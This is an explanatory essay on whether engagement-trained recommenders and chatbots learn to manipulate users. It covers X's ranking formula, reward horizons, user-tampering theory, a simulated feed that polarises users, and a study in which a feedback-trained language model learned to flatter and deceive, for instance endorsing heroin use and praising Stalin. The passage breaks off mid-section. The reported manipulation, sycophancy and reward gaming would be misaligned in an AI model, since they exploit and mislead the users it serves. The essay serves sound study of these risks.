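# Does optimising for engagement inevitably teach platforms to manipulate their users, and can consent rules prevent it?

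## What engagement reward is, and what would count as manipulation

Engagement is anything an online platform can measure about how people use it, such as clicks, watch time, replies, ratings and return visits. Social networks and video sites use these measurements to decide what to show each person next, and some chatbot makers use ratings from users to adjust how the chatbot answers. For about a decade, researchers have worried that a learning system rewarded only for engagement would drift towards exploiting people's weaknesses if doing so brought in more engagement than serving them well, whether or not anyone at the company intended it. One common legal answer is to require permission, which means that users agree to the practice or can at least turn it off. How serious the worry is, and how much permission could help, depends on exactly what the system is rewarded for and what counts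 as manipulation.

### How behaviour becomes a reward

X, formerly Twitter, is a convenient feed to start with, because the company has published much of its code. In the notes to a release of May 2026, X (2026) describes how its For You feed ranks posts. The software gathers candidates from accounts the reader follows and from the rest of the site. A neural network then takes the reader's history (what they liked, answered, shared) and estimates, for each candidate, the probability of fifteen reactions. Among them are liking the post, replying, reposting, lingering over it, blocking the author and reporting the post. A weighted sum turns the estimates into one score:

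score = Σ (weight of the reaction × its probability)

Posts with higher scores appear higher in the feed. Blocks, mutes and reports carry negative weights, so a reader's displeasure lowers a post's score only to the extent that the reader seems likely to take one of those actions. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* described the 2023 version of this formula as the first that any major platform had published.

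The weights given to different reactions affect how posts rank. Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, give the 2023 weights as 13.5 for a reply, 1.0 for a retweet and 0.5 for a like, so one reply counts as much as 27 likes. A post with a 2% chance of a reply and a 10% chance of a like scores 0.27 + 0.05 = 0.32. It ranks above a post with a 0.5% chance of a reply and a 40% chance of a like, which scores about 0.27. In the weights X published in August 2026, a reply is worth only 5.0. If the weight of a like had stayed at 0.5, the second post would rank higher, with about 0.23 against 0.15. Such reversals are probably rare. When Li and Gao applied the full set of new weights to their reconstruction of the feed, the order of posts barely changed. They also distinguish between estimating the reactions, which is forecasting, and setting the weights, which is the platform's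 judgement about what each reaction is worth.

ChatGPT works differently, as OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains. In one part of its training, the model writes responses to a prompt, a set of reward signals rates them, and training makes the higher-rated responses more likely. The signals cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. In April 2025 an update to the GPT-4o model added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. The small group of users who tried it before launch had seemed to like it. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after the rollout finished. Its early assessment was that the thumbs signal was one of several changes that had together weakened the main reward signal,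 which had until then held the flattery in check.

A *reward* is the number that training pushes up. An *interaction policy* is the rule, produced by training, that decides what the system shows or says next given what it knows about the user. ChatGPT's policy is the model itself. On X, the link between training and policy is looser, because training only improves the forecasts and the sorting step does the maximising.

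### How far ahead the system looks

X's published ranker predicts how a given reader will react to a given post. Its formula has no term for any effect the post has on the reader's later habits.

A *bandit* (named after the one-armed bandit, or slot machine) learns by trying the available options, recording the reward from each, and favouring the most rewarding one while still occasionally sampling the others. Many news and advertising systems work this way. A bandit deliberately experiments on its users, which a predictor does not do, but both count only the reward from the current choice.

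*Reinforcement learning* also counts later rewards. Chen, Beutel and colleagues (2019), in *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System*, set out how YouTube applied it to video recommendations. Write *s* for the user's state, *a* for the video recommended and *r*(*s*, *a*) for the reward that follows, which is zero if the user doesn't click. The policy π(*a* | *s*) gives the probability of recommending each video to a user in that state. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected sum

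*r*(*s*₀, *a*₀) + *r*(*s*₁, *a*₁) + *r*(*s*₂, *a*₂) + …

which is the *accumulated reward*. The set-up has one more ingredient, a transition probability: how likely each next state of the user is, given the present state and the video just shown. In other words, the mathematics has a place for the fact that recommendations change people. When Chen and colleagues tested their method in a simplified simulation, they assumed that fact away, so that each choice stood alone, and what remained was in effect a bandit problem.

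The system's *horizon* is the number of future interactions included in the sum. At YouTube, it covered 4 to 10 hours.

Suppose one video will hold a viewer for ten minutes tonight, and another will hold them for only six but opens a long series that people tend to finish because they have started it. A predictor or a bandit picks the first video, while a reinforcement learner with a long enough horizon picks the second. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) uses a similar series to illustrate how a recommender that maximises engagement might exploit the sunk-cost fallacy.

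Platforms have had respectable reasons for optimising over longer periods. *PrefRec* (2022), a paper on training recommenders from preferences, notes that existing systems optimise immediate engagement very well, and that long-term engagement is more desirable but much harder to improve. According to Carroll and colleagues, platforms originally made the switch partly to reduce clickbait. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first post on the April update, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. However, a system that optimises over a period long enough to account for users' regret can also benefit from making them form habits.

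A short horizon does not rule out manipulation, though. A model that only predicts reactions can learn that angry or sensational wording draws them, and rank such posts higher. Carroll and colleagues think it plausible that this has happened, and note that companies have had to use explicit rules to demote angry and clickbait posts. They also cite an argument by Krueger and colleagues that a company which repeatedly retrains and retunes its models, keeping the versions that do best for the business, can end up favouring long-term strategies even when each model is optimised only for the next click.

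### The argument of 2017

Albanie, Shakespeare and Gunter (2017), in *Unknowable Manipulators*, gave the worry an early and fairly complete statement. Their subject is the "curator algorithm", meaning all the processes by which a social network chooses what each user sees. Laid out in steps, the argument runs:

1. A social network has to keep its users and has to sell things to them. It leaves the choice of content to a curator algorithm and tunes that algorithm for profit, or for a stand-in such as the time a user spends on the site each day.
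2. The algorithm has a detailed record of every user, a huge number of users to try things on, and a quick measurement of how each one responds.
3. Human behaviour has regularities that something can exploit. Casinos, for example, hand out surprise rewards to keep gamblers playing through a losing streak.
4. Reinforcement learning searches for whatever strategy scores best, and it has a record of finding strategies that no person had thought of.
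5. The score does not separate strategies that help the user from strategies that harm them.
6. So a sufficiently sophisticated curator algorithm can learn to manipulate its users, without the operator intending it and possibly without the operator noticing.

Albanie and colleagues conclude that optimising for engagement can lead to manipulation, but they do not claim that it must. They allow that many of the strategies an algorithm finds will do users no harm.

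The argument depends mostly on the claim about search, and the 2017 evidence for it was thin. Albanie and colleagues point to AlphaGo, which beat top Go players with moves people found baffling, and to a program that learned to win an Atari boxing game by trapping its opponent in a corner. But such programs could practise without limit in simulation or against themselves. Chen and colleagues say that YouTube could not, because nobody could simulate viewers realistically. Finding out what reward a recommendation would bring meant making it to a real person, and crude random experiments would have produced inappropriate recommendations. The 2017 paper also cites companies that discovered by trial and error, before the 2016 US election, that fake political stories drew the most clicks, but people did the searching. Even the study it cites to show that reinforcement learning suits content selection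 is about a contextual bandit, a type of reinforcement learning that takes the user's traits into account but not later rewards.

None of this refutes the step. YouTube did find a tolerable way to experiment, by serving partly randomised recommendations to 5% of its users in one test, and that is a very large sample. But these points do mean that we need to observe whether real learners find manipulative strategies, because we can't settle it by analogy with games.

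Albanie and colleagues sort manipulation into three orders, using the example of a bar owner who wants to sell more drinks. In first-order manipulation, both the approach and the aim are obvious: the owner asks customers to buy another drink. In second-order manipulation, the approach is indirect but the aim is still obvious, as when the owner puts up advertisements of people enjoying a drink. In third-order manipulation, the approach is indirect and the customer can't see how it works, as when the owner gives away heavily salted snacks to make customers thirsty. The online equivalent they give is an algorithm used to sell energy drinks that learns to show a student whatever will keep them up at night. The boundaries between the orders depend on the target, since an experienced drinker knows why the snacks are salted.

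On this account, extensive data on users, strategies too complex for people to understand, and fast feedback on what works make the third order a real risk. All three have probably strengthened since. X says in its notes that it has removed every hand-engineered feature from its ranker, which now learns what is relevant from each user's history of engagement. Chen and colleagues report that YouTube's model trained continuously on events less than a day old.

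A system can be opaque to outsiders or to its own operator. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, studied the first kind by measuring how much an outsider can learn from the code X released in 2025. They traced each decision behind the finished timeline back to its source and found 13 places where running code depends on a model, service, list or setting that the release leaves out. The parts that filter and rank posts were among the least inspectable, and became harder to inspect after X brought its language model, Grok, into the process. A company could end this kind of opacity by publishing more. Albanie and colleagues described a harder problem, a strategy that the system's own operator can't read. The move from hand-built rules to large neural networks tends to make this problem worse too, and X isn't the only company making that move. Bekavac and Mayer quote Mark Zuckerberg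 telling investors that Meta is merging language models with its recommendation systems.

### Four tests for manipulation

The 2017 paper defines manipulation as "deliberately influencing a person's behaviour to benefit some objective". This is too broad, because it includes asking a customer to buy a drink. It also fits badly with the paper's thesis, because it requires the influence to be deliberate, while the thesis concerns manipulation that nobody intended. Philosophers have not agreed on a better definition, even for manipulation between humans. Carroll and colleagues therefore break the idea into four components that rival definitions combine in different ways: incentive, covertness, harm and intent.

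A system has an *incentive* for a behaviour when that behaviour would raise the reward it receives in training. For simple recommenders, one can prove from the structure of the problem that such an incentive exists. An incentive alone isn't manipulation, because the system may never act on it. Manipulation can also arise without an incentive, since a language model may pick up manipulative habits just by imitating the novels and arguments in its training text.

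*Covertness* is the degree to which a person is unaware of how the system is trying to change what they do, believe or want. Carroll and colleagues think it likely that manipulation requires it, and they use it to mark the borders. Someone who knows about the influence and meaningfully agrees to it has met with persuasion; someone who knows and does not agree has met with coercion. The difficulty lies in saying what the person has to be unaware of. Everybody knows that the feed has an algorithm behind it. Hardly anybody knows what a reply is worth. (Whether a person can agree in advance to influence whose workings stay hidden is a problem of its own.)

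*Harm* is perhaps the hardest test to apply. The natural approach is to ask whether the person would have been better off without the influence, but "without" could mean a chronological feed, a competitor's feed or no feed at all, and people's opinions change over time anyway. Some researchers have tried to avoid the question by counting all intentional influence as manipulation, but that definition is far too broad. It would include software that chooses the order of a pupil's maths exercises, whose purpose is to change what the pupil believes.

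The definitions differ most on the remaining criterion, *intent*. Susser and colleagues, as Carroll and colleagues report, require manipulation to be intentional as well as covert. Baron requires only that the manipulator pursue some aim and be reckless about the means. Kenton and colleagues, writing about language agents, do not require intent. Carroll and colleagues say that a system has intent when it can be understood as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. A learned policy may well fail that test, because a recommender may only map histories to videos, with no readable model of the viewer and no step that evaluates consequences. Even if a system does something like planning, there is no accepted method for detecting it.

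Yet a policy can fail the test and still act exactly as a schemer would. A bar owner who knows nothing about salt or thirst might put out a different free snack each week and keep whichever one coincides with the highest takings. After a year, the bar serves salted peanuts. The owner never planned to make anyone thirsty, but his customers are as thirsty as if he had. Training on reward works the same way. It keeps the behaviour that earned the most reward, so selection can produce what a human manipulator would arrive at through foresight.

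We can separate accidental manipulation from a settled habit without any view about what goes on inside the machine. The test is whether the behaviour persists because it earns reward, and so would fade if the reward changed. This answers a decent argument for still requiring intent, which is that a system trying things at random will sometimes manipulate by accident, and it would be odd to class that with a habit. Carroll and colleagues are firm that responsibility stays with the designers. Baron's idea of recklessness applies better to a company that keeps rewarding a signal it knows to be exploitable than to the model.

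The GPT-4o update shows that a case can meet some tests for manipulation without clearly meeting others. The incentive existed if OpenAI is right that user feedback can favour agreeable answers. The influence was at least partly covert, because the company had not proactively announced the change and users could not tell flattery from a sincere assessment. On harm, OpenAI raised concerns about mental health and emotional over-reliance but did not say how many people were affected. Its account contains no evidence of planning by the model. A definition that requires intent would therefore not count the episode as manipulation, which seems a good reason not to require intent when studying what training on engagement produces.

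A workable definition of manipulation for learned systems is therefore *influence that exploits or bypasses a person's reasoning instead of informing it*. This covers the salted snacks but not the plain request to buy a drink. Advertisements fall in between, and no available definition classifies them cleanly. The definition treats harm as a separate question, which usefully allows one to call a nudge manipulative and still think it did some good.

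Carroll and colleagues treat *deception* as manipulation that works through false beliefs, and report broad agreement that a deceiver intends to cause a belief they think is false. For a learned policy, we can again replace intent with reward, so deception means causing a false belief because that belief serves the system's reward. Plenty of manipulation needs no falsehood. For example, telling someone about real recent crashes may be enough to keep them off a plane.

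### Three meanings of "unavoidable"

People who call manipulation by engagement-driven systems inevitable may be making any of three claims, and evidence for one often gives little support to the others.

They may mean that *the motive is always present*, because any system rewarded for what people do could earn more by changing those people in some way. This claim is about the structure of the problem, and in simple cases it can be settled mathematically. But "always" looks too strong. Carroll and colleagues observe that a system with little power over people has little to gain by trying to change them, so the motive depends on what the system can do as well as what it is rewarded for.

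Or they may mean that *a capable learner always acts on the motive*. This is an empirical claim about training. Limited data, too little training, a model that is too small, or a search that settles on a merely decent strategy can each keep a learner from acting on the motive. These obstacles all shrink as systems improve, so the claim is limited to capable learners, and results from older systems can't conclusively refute it. Testing it requires experiments in which manipulation would increase reward and researchers can check whether it appears.

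The last possibility is that *no workable remedy exists*. Willis, a legal scholar whom Carroll and colleagues cite, comes close to this view. She treats the manipulation of consumers as inevitable once companies use AI systems designed to maximise profit, and expects enforcement to be very hard unless the law and its standards of evidence change. Technical researchers are less pessimistic. Albanie and colleagues proposed a partial firewall that would restrict the feedback reaching the algorithm. Carroll and colleagues list other remedies: limiting what the system can do to people, adding a penalty for influence to the reward, or training the system on the false assumption that its outputs leave certain parts of the user unchanged. Manipulation would be unavoidable in this sense only if every such remedy failed, either because it did not work or because no platform would accept the loss of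 engagement.

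## Why changing the user can raise accumulated reward

Whether an engagement reward gives a system an incentive to change people depends partly on arithmetic, as an invented example shows. A feed shows a user one post at a time and receives a reward of 1 for every click. The user clicks ordinary posts with probability 0.5 and provocative posts with probability 0.3. Seeing two provocative posts changes the user's outlook, and from then on they click posts that match the new outlook with probability 0.75, up from 0.5 before the change.

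Over ten posts, a policy that shows only ordinary posts gets 10 × 0.5 = 5.0 clicks on average. A policy that shows two provocative posts, then eight matching ones, gets 2 × 0.3 + 8 × 0.75 = 6.6.

| Posts counted | Ordinary posts only | Two provocative posts, then matching ones |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.35 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 2.1 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 6.6 |
| 30 | 15.0 | 21.6 |

The provocation costs 0.4 clicks up front, and every matching post afterwards earns back 0.25, so the fourth post tips the balance. A system with a horizon of three posts does better by leaving the user alone, and a system with a horizon of four does better by changing them. The user and the posts are the same in both cases. (YouTube's horizon, measured in hours, has room for a good many more than four videos.)

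The sum also doesn't include what the user thinks of the change. The feed gets 6.6 clicks from a user who becomes angrier and regrets it, and the same number from one who sits through two dull introductory videos and comes to love chess.

Many learning systems have no fixed cut-off and instead use a *discount factor*, written γ, a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks each reward the later it comes. A click one post from now counts γ, a click two posts from now γ², and so on. For an endless series of posts, the provocation in the example pays when its discounted cost is smaller than its discounted gain:

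0.2(1 + γ) < 0.25γ² / (1 − γ)

which holds for any γ above two-thirds.

A short horizon protects the user less than the table suggests, because the change can begin by accident. Suppose the user has already come across one provocative post. A second provocative post followed by a matching post now earns 0.3 + 0.75 = 1.05, against 1.0 for two ordinary posts, so a horizon of two is enough for the system to complete the change. Once the user has changed, even a system that counts only the next click will choose matching posts, because they get more clicks.

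A bandit algorithm can change users' preferences by accident, since it tries out options as it goes. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2024) models a bandit that treats each user's preferences as fixed even though its recommendations are shifting them.

### What a longer horizon adds and removes

Researchers have given conflicting advice about how long horizons should be. Some recommended keeping them short so that systems have no reason to influence people. Others gave examples in which influencing people raises reward within a single step, or suggested that a longer horizon would remove some bad incentives. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) reconcile these views in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* by separating three effects of lengthening the horizon.

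One effect of a longer horizon is that the system can learn forms of influence that take more steps. A system trained on series of three steps can never carry out a five-step form of influence in training. Another effect, shown in the table, is that the system has more time to make up for reward it loses at first by influencing the user. In their illustration, a feed can turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Bob hates the first piece of conspiracy content, which scores −100. After that he likes it, and each further piece scores +100, so the feed's total reward is positive from the third piece onwards.

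They also prove a general version of this arithmetic for problems in which the user has two possible states of mind and some action reliably and irreversibly moves them from the original state to the new one. If the best long-run average reward after the change is higher than the best available without it, then over a long enough horizon every optimal policy changes the user. Any reward lost in making the change is lost only once, while the gain keeps accumulating, so even a small gain per step eventually exceeds the loss.

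The invented example assumes that the user never changes back, and the result depends on how long the change lasts. If the user returned to normal after a single matching post, the feed would give up 0.4 clicks to gain 0.25 and would lose clicks over any horizon. If the change lasted for just two posts, the feed could gain clicks overall by provoking the user again and again. The feed therefore has an incentive to cause even a temporary change, as long as it lasts long enough to make up for the lost clicks.

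The remaining effect works in the other direction, because a longer horizon can make a system account for later losses of engagement. Clickbait gets a click now but makes the user trust the feed less later. A system that counts only the next click will keep choosing clickbait, while one that counts enough later clicks will stop if the lost trust eventually reduces engagement. Carroll and colleagues conclude that no choice of horizon is guaranteed to remove every incentive to influence people. Some manipulation raises reward immediately, as chatbot experiments have found, and some does so only after a delay.

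A recommender that plans further ahead can also accumulate more reward without changing its users. *Modeling Churn in Recommender Systems with Aggregated Preferences* (2025) gives an example with two equally common types of user and two categories of content. One type likes category A 95% of the time and the other only 10%, while both like category B about 80% of the time. A one-step recommender picks B, which has the better average. But the paper's calculation counts the items a user likes before the first one they dislike, and by that measure always recommending A averages 9.55 per user, against about 4 for always recommending B. The paper also proves that the shortfall from planning only one step ahead can be arbitrarily large.

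That result is a reason to plan ahead, but it is also somewhat troubling. Recommending A accumulates more reward by serving half the users extremely well and losing the other half almost at once. It does so without changing anyone's preferences, but partly by failing the users who leave.

### Finding the motive in a diagram

Calculating the reward from every possible feed would be impractical, so researchers have looked for ways to identify an incentive to change the user from the structure of the problem. They draw a *causal influence diagram*, in which a square represents the system's decision, a diamond its reward, and circles the other relevant variables. A solid arrow shows that one thing can affect another. A dashed arrow into a square shows what information the system has when it decides.

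Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, use a content recommender as one of their examples. In their diagram, arrows run from the posts shown to the user's opinions, and from those opinions to clicks. They say that there is an *instrumental control incentive* on a variable *X* if, under every optimal policy,

E[*U* with *X* as it would be under decision *d*] ≠ E[*U*]

where *U* is the total reward and *d* is some decision the system could have made. In other words, keep everything else about the system's actual choice, but let *X* develop as though the system had chosen *d*. If the expected reward changes, then the system's effect on *X* is a means of earning it.

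In the invented example, the best policy over ten posts earns 6.6 expected clicks. If the user saw those same ten posts but held the opinions they would have had after seeing only ordinary ones, the expected number of clicks would fall to 2 × 0.3 + 8 × 0.5 = 4.6. The difference of 2.0 clicks is what the feed earns through the change in the user.

Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram admits such an incentive on *X* exactly when a path of arrows leads from the decision to *X* and on to the reward. "Admits" means only that some set of numbers consistent with the arrows would produce the incentive, while other sets might not. They acknowledge that a diagram can't be used to compare the strength of two incentives, and that someone has to know the causal relationships before drawing it.

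In *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, which presents an earlier version of the theory, Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020) point out that the recommender's incentive depends on content affecting opinions and opinions affecting the reward. They see little hope of stopping content from affecting opinions, so the remaining option is to change what the system is rewarded for.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell has argued that a system of this kind "changes you in a way that makes you more predictable". This mechanism differs slightly from the one in the invented example. Suppose a user clicks on half the sport posts and half the politics posts they see, so that a feed earns 0.5 per post whatever it shows. If the user came to click on 90% of politics posts and 10% of sport posts, their average interest across the two topics would be the same, but a feed that showed only politics would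 earn 0.9 per post. A platform can therefore gain from narrowing someone's tastes without increasing their overall interest.

A control incentive is different from an intention. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) ties intention to the reasons an agent chose its policy, whereas a control incentive depends on whether an optimal policy would benefit from controlling the variable. Both require the same kind of path in the diagram, so the diagram can't be used to distinguish them.

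### User tampering, learnable and exploited

*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2023) applies this method to recommenders that use reinforcement learning. It starts from the same kind of decision process as YouTube's. In a state *S*, the system takes an action *A* (a recommendation) and earns a reward *R*, and a transition function gives the probability of each next state.

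The state in their model is a record of behaviour, such as clicks by topic over the past hour or day, and very different people can have the same record. Kasirzadeh and Evans imagine two students, Alice and Bob, who have each clicked on the same three articles about student politics. Alice is interested in politics, while Bob clicked because his friends were in the photographs. The system can't tell them apart, but Alice is more likely to click on an article about national politics. An accurate diagram therefore needs an extra circle, which they label θ, for the opinions and interests the system can't observe.

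A recommendation can then earn reward by two routes. One is the route the designers had in mind: the system recommends an article, the user clicks, the record shows the click, and the reward follows. The other takes longer:

*A*₁ → θ₂ → *S*₃ → *R*₂

The recommendation at step 1 changes the user's hidden opinions by step 2. Those opinions affect how the user responds to the second recommendation. The response enters the record at step 3, and the reward for the second recommendation depends on that record. The system can learn to raise its reward this way without an explicit model of θ, because it only needs to find that some sequences of recommendations lead to more clicks than others.

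Kasirzadeh and Evans define *user tampering* in two stages. It is *learnable* if and only if the algorithm has an instrumental goal to affect θ at some step. Such a goal requires both that the algorithm's recommendations can change θ and that some particular change would raise expected reward. The path in the diagram is necessary for this goal but not sufficient. More generally, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) note in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* that such diagrams can rule out an instrumental goal but can never prove that one exists.

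An algorithm *exploits* user tampering if and only if, in at least one state, its learned policy recommends something different from what it would have recommended after the same training in a world where recommendations could not affect preferences. The feed in the invented example meets this definition when its horizon is ten, because it learns to show provocative posts that it would not have learned to show if they changed nobody.

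Tampering must be learnable before a system can exploit it, but learnable tampering may go unexploited because training may not find the profitable strategy. Kasirzadeh and Evans chose which algorithm to test because of this possibility.

The definition of exploitation is useful, but it is broader than manipulation. It covers a music service that plays easy jazz first because listeners will then enjoy harder jazz. Taken literally, it even covers a feed that avoids clickbait because clickbait would put users off. That feed would use clickbait if it never put users off, so its policy differs between the two cases and counts as exploiting user tampering. The definition identifies policies that depend on the system's power over people's preferences, whether or not they use that power to exploit or bypass someone's reasoning.

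Nobody could apply the definition directly to a platform in use either, because that would require training a second copy of the system on people whom recommendations can't affect.

### Why the reward function is still intact

In *reward-function tampering*, a system interferes with whatever calculates its reward. Everitt and colleagues illustrate it with a grid in which an agent is meant to earn points for collecting diamonds and lose them for collecting rocks. The grid also contains switches that set how much each object is worth. An optimal standard agent flips the switches until both are worth a point, then collects everything. Russell has hypothesised that social media algorithms influence users' emotions to get more likes. Everitt and colleagues suggest that, if so, this would be a present-day case of reward tampering, assuming the algorithms were meant to serve useful content.

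Kasirzadeh and Evans disagree about how to classify this. A platform's reward function assigns a fixed value to a click. In the invented example, a click is worth 1 both before and after the provocation. The feed has changed the chance that a post will produce a click, which is part of the transition function, so an engineer who checked the reward code for interference would find nothing wrong.

Carroll and colleagues describe the same behaviour as a change in the user's own reward function, since the user comes to evaluate the same content differently. Both descriptions are coherent, and the right one depends on whether "reward" means the platform's count of clicks or the user's view of what they are getting.

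Several remedies for reward-function tampering assume that the hidden parameters the system is meant to serve have no effect on the next state. This is true in the grid, where a diamond's true value doesn't affect where the diamonds are, but it is false of recommenders. On a platform, the user's real interests determine what they click, and the state records those clicks. A designer could satisfy the assumption by removing every trace of users' responses from the state, but the system would then have nothing to learn from. Kasirzadeh and Evans conclude that three of the proposed designs don't carry over to recommenders. A fourth, which rewards predicted engagement instead of actual engagement, might carry over, though it has other problems, which are discussed with the other attempts to change the reward.

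### A simulated feed that polarises its users

To see whether a learner would take the longer route through users' opinions, Kasirzadeh and Evans built a small simulation. A recommender makes 30 recommendations in a row to one user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing news source. It earns 1 for each click and nothing otherwise, with γ set at 0.999, so a click at the end of the series counts almost as much as one at the beginning. There are five users, each with a starting probability of clicking on each source:

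| User | Left-wing source | Centrist source | Right-wing source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong left | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Moderate left | 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.1 |
| Centrist | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Moderate right | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.3 |
| Strong right | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

When a left-wing user receives a right-wing article, the simulation multiplies their probability of clicking on left-wing articles by a random factor that averages more than 1, up to a maximum probability of 0.75. It does the same in reverse for right-wing users and leaves centrists unchanged. This rule roughly models a finding by the sociologist Christopher Bail and others that exposure to opposing views on social media can make people more partisan.

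The recommender was trained by *Q-learning*, which estimates the total reward that will follow each combination of state and action. After each recommendation, the method adjusts the estimate towards the reward just received plus the best estimate for the next state. Later clicks therefore affect the estimates for the recommendations that led to them. The state consisted only of six counts, the numbers of articles shown and clicked from each source. It did not include the users' click probabilities or identify which of the five users was receiving the recommendations.

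Kasirzadeh and Evans ran the trained policy for 10,000 further episodes with each user. With the two left-wing users, it recommended centrist and left-wing articles for roughly the first quarter of the episodes, which revealed the user's leaning. In the second quarter it mostly recommended right-wing articles, which these users rarely clicked. For the second half it went back to left-wing articles, which they now clicked more often than before. With right-wing users, the policy followed the same pattern with left and right reversed. The centrist, on whom the polarising rule had no effect, mainly got centrist articles.

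The centrist is an informative control, because the same trained policy polarised the users for whom this could raise reward and left alone the one for whom it could not. The pattern also appeared with four users who were not part of the training, and it recurred with small variations when Kasirzadeh and Evans retrained the system. They did not train a comparison policy in a world without the polarising rule, as their definition of exploitation requires. But it is hard to think why the system would show a user a run of articles they hardly ever click, after it has had the chance to learn their leaning, unless changing the user raised later reward.

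If we generously assume that the three phases were cleanly separated and that the strong-left user reached the 0.75 cap by halfway, this strategy would earn at most 15 clicks. The first quarter would bring at most 3, the second quarter 0.75 and the second half 11.25. A recommender that knew the user's leaning from the start and showed only left-wing articles would get 12, so the gain from changing the user is real but modest, at least in this case.

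Kasirzadeh and Evans also tested a crude policy that recommended articles at random for the first ten, then stuck with whichever source had done best. It accumulated about as much reward as the learned policy. They find this alarming because training converged on the polarising policy even though one without deliberate polarisation was available at similar reward. The result could also be encouraging, since a platform that gave up the polarising strategy might lose very little reward. But the comparison can't settle which reading is right, because the ten random recommendations include about three right-wing articles, and those polarise a left-wing user too. The crude policy therefore got part of the gain from polarisation by accident, much as a bandit could in the invented example.

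The simulation's main weakness as evidence about the world is that the polarising effect is built into it. The paper acknowledges this and describes its model of polarisation as greatly simplified. The result shows what a learner does *if* certain recommendations make users more partisan and therefore more profitable. It can't show that real recommendations have this effect, or how large it is.

Even a weak effect would create the motive. Suppose the recommender has identified the strong-left user and has 30 recommendations left. Showing one right-wing article instead of a left-wing one loses 0.3 clicks on average. If that article raises the user's probability of clicking on left-wing articles by only 3%, from 0.4 to 0.412, the other 29 recommendations gain about 0.35 clicks in total. With only ten recommendations left, the rise would have to be more than 8% to make up for the loss. A platform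 that maximises clicks over a long period can therefore have a motive to exploit effects so small that researchers would struggle to detect them in any one person.

The choice of algorithm also limits what the result shows. Kasirzadeh and Evans used the simple form of Q-learning because, unlike the deep neural-network versions that large recommenders need, it provably converges on the optimal policy. A deep version might have settled on a harmless policy and missed one with a higher reward, and the experiment would then have revealed little about the incentive. But the guarantee of convergence also means that if polarising users is the best strategy in the simulation, a learner with enough training will find it. The simulation therefore comes closer to proving that the incentive can exist than to testing whether commercial systems discover it. It adds to the 2017 argument a complete strategy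 of finding out users' views, provoking them and then collecting the resulting reward, which the learner developed from clicks alone without being programmed to.

Like the game-playing programs in the 2017 argument, the recommender could practise without limit. Its five simulated users also stayed for all 30 recommendations, however little they liked them, whereas a real platform that provokes people may lose them. Kasirzadeh and Evans conclude that combining an engagement reward with an algorithm that can estimate how one recommendation affects the success of the next "poses inevitable risks". The simulation supports that claim about risk, but it doesn't show that every such system will end up manipulating people, because that depends on how much real users change, how long the change lasts and whether they stay.

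## What happened when language models were trained on user feedback

The recommender that Kasirzadeh and Evans simulated could only choose between left-wing, centrist and right-wing articles. A chatbot composes its own replies, so it has many more ways to get a good rating, including flattery, false reassurance and leaving things out. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Targeted Manipulation and Deception Emerge When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a language model on ratings from simulated users and found that it quickly learned such behaviours. This was an early result on a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct (8 billion parameters). The revised version of the paper, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2025), is worded slightly more cautiously. For example, its abstract drops the word "surgically" from the description of how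 models target vulnerable users.

The experiments concern *gameable feedback*, which a system can make more positive in ways that harm or mislead the person giving it. Williams and colleagues list several reasons people might give such feedback. People like hearing that they are right. They rate an answer before they have experienced its consequences, and they can't see everything a chatbot did on their behalf. A few may reward bad behaviour on purpose.

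### The training loop

Companies mostly get ratings as a thumbs up or thumbs down on a single answer. The usual way of training on human preferences needs people to compare two answers to the same prompt, so Williams and colleagues used Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), a method that can learn from single answers marked good or bad. Each round of training had four steps:

1. The current model talks to a large batch of simulated users.
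2. Another language model, with instructions to take the user's point of view, rates each reply from 1 to 10.
3. The sixteenth of conversations with the highest ratings count as thumbs up, and the sixteenth with the lowest count as thumbs down. The rest play no part.
4. KTO makes replies like the thumbs-up examples more likely and replies like the thumbs-down examples less likely. The next round starts from the updated model.

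A copy of Llama-3-8B-Instruct provided the ratings in three of the four settings. GPT-4o-mini provided them in the fourth, where Llama's ratings weren't realistic enough. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 130,000 situations to open the conversations, so that none was repeated. Training continued until the ratings stopped rising. The researchers then evaluated the version with the highest ratings, reasonably assuming that a company would choose that one too.

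In the experiments, harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and grew more extreme as training continued, even though Llama-3-8B-Instruct had already been through safety training and KTO can only reinforce replies that the model happens to produce. Picking examples from the extremes magnifies rare behaviour. Suppose one reply in a hundred encourages a user's bad idea, and those replies get the best ratings. The positive examples come from the top sixteenth of conversations, or 6.25%, so encouragement would make up 16% of them. The next version of the model would encourage bad ideas more often, and the process would repeat with each round.

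### What the model learned in four settings

Before training, the model behaved well in all four settings, except for some bad advice in one. After training on users who all gave gameable feedback, it behaved badly in all four.

In the *therapy* setting, users describe a problem such as gambling, drinking or theft, and want permission to give in to it. The model learned to give permission, sometimes with practical tips. One user was a chef who had promised to stay off heroin after an overdose. The model told the chef that a small hit before a critic's visit was a great idea.

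In the *political* setting, users ask about contested topics and prefer answers that match their ideology. The model learned to infer a user's ideology from the question and agree with it, however extreme. For example, it praised Stalin to a user who wondered whether change sometimes needs violence.

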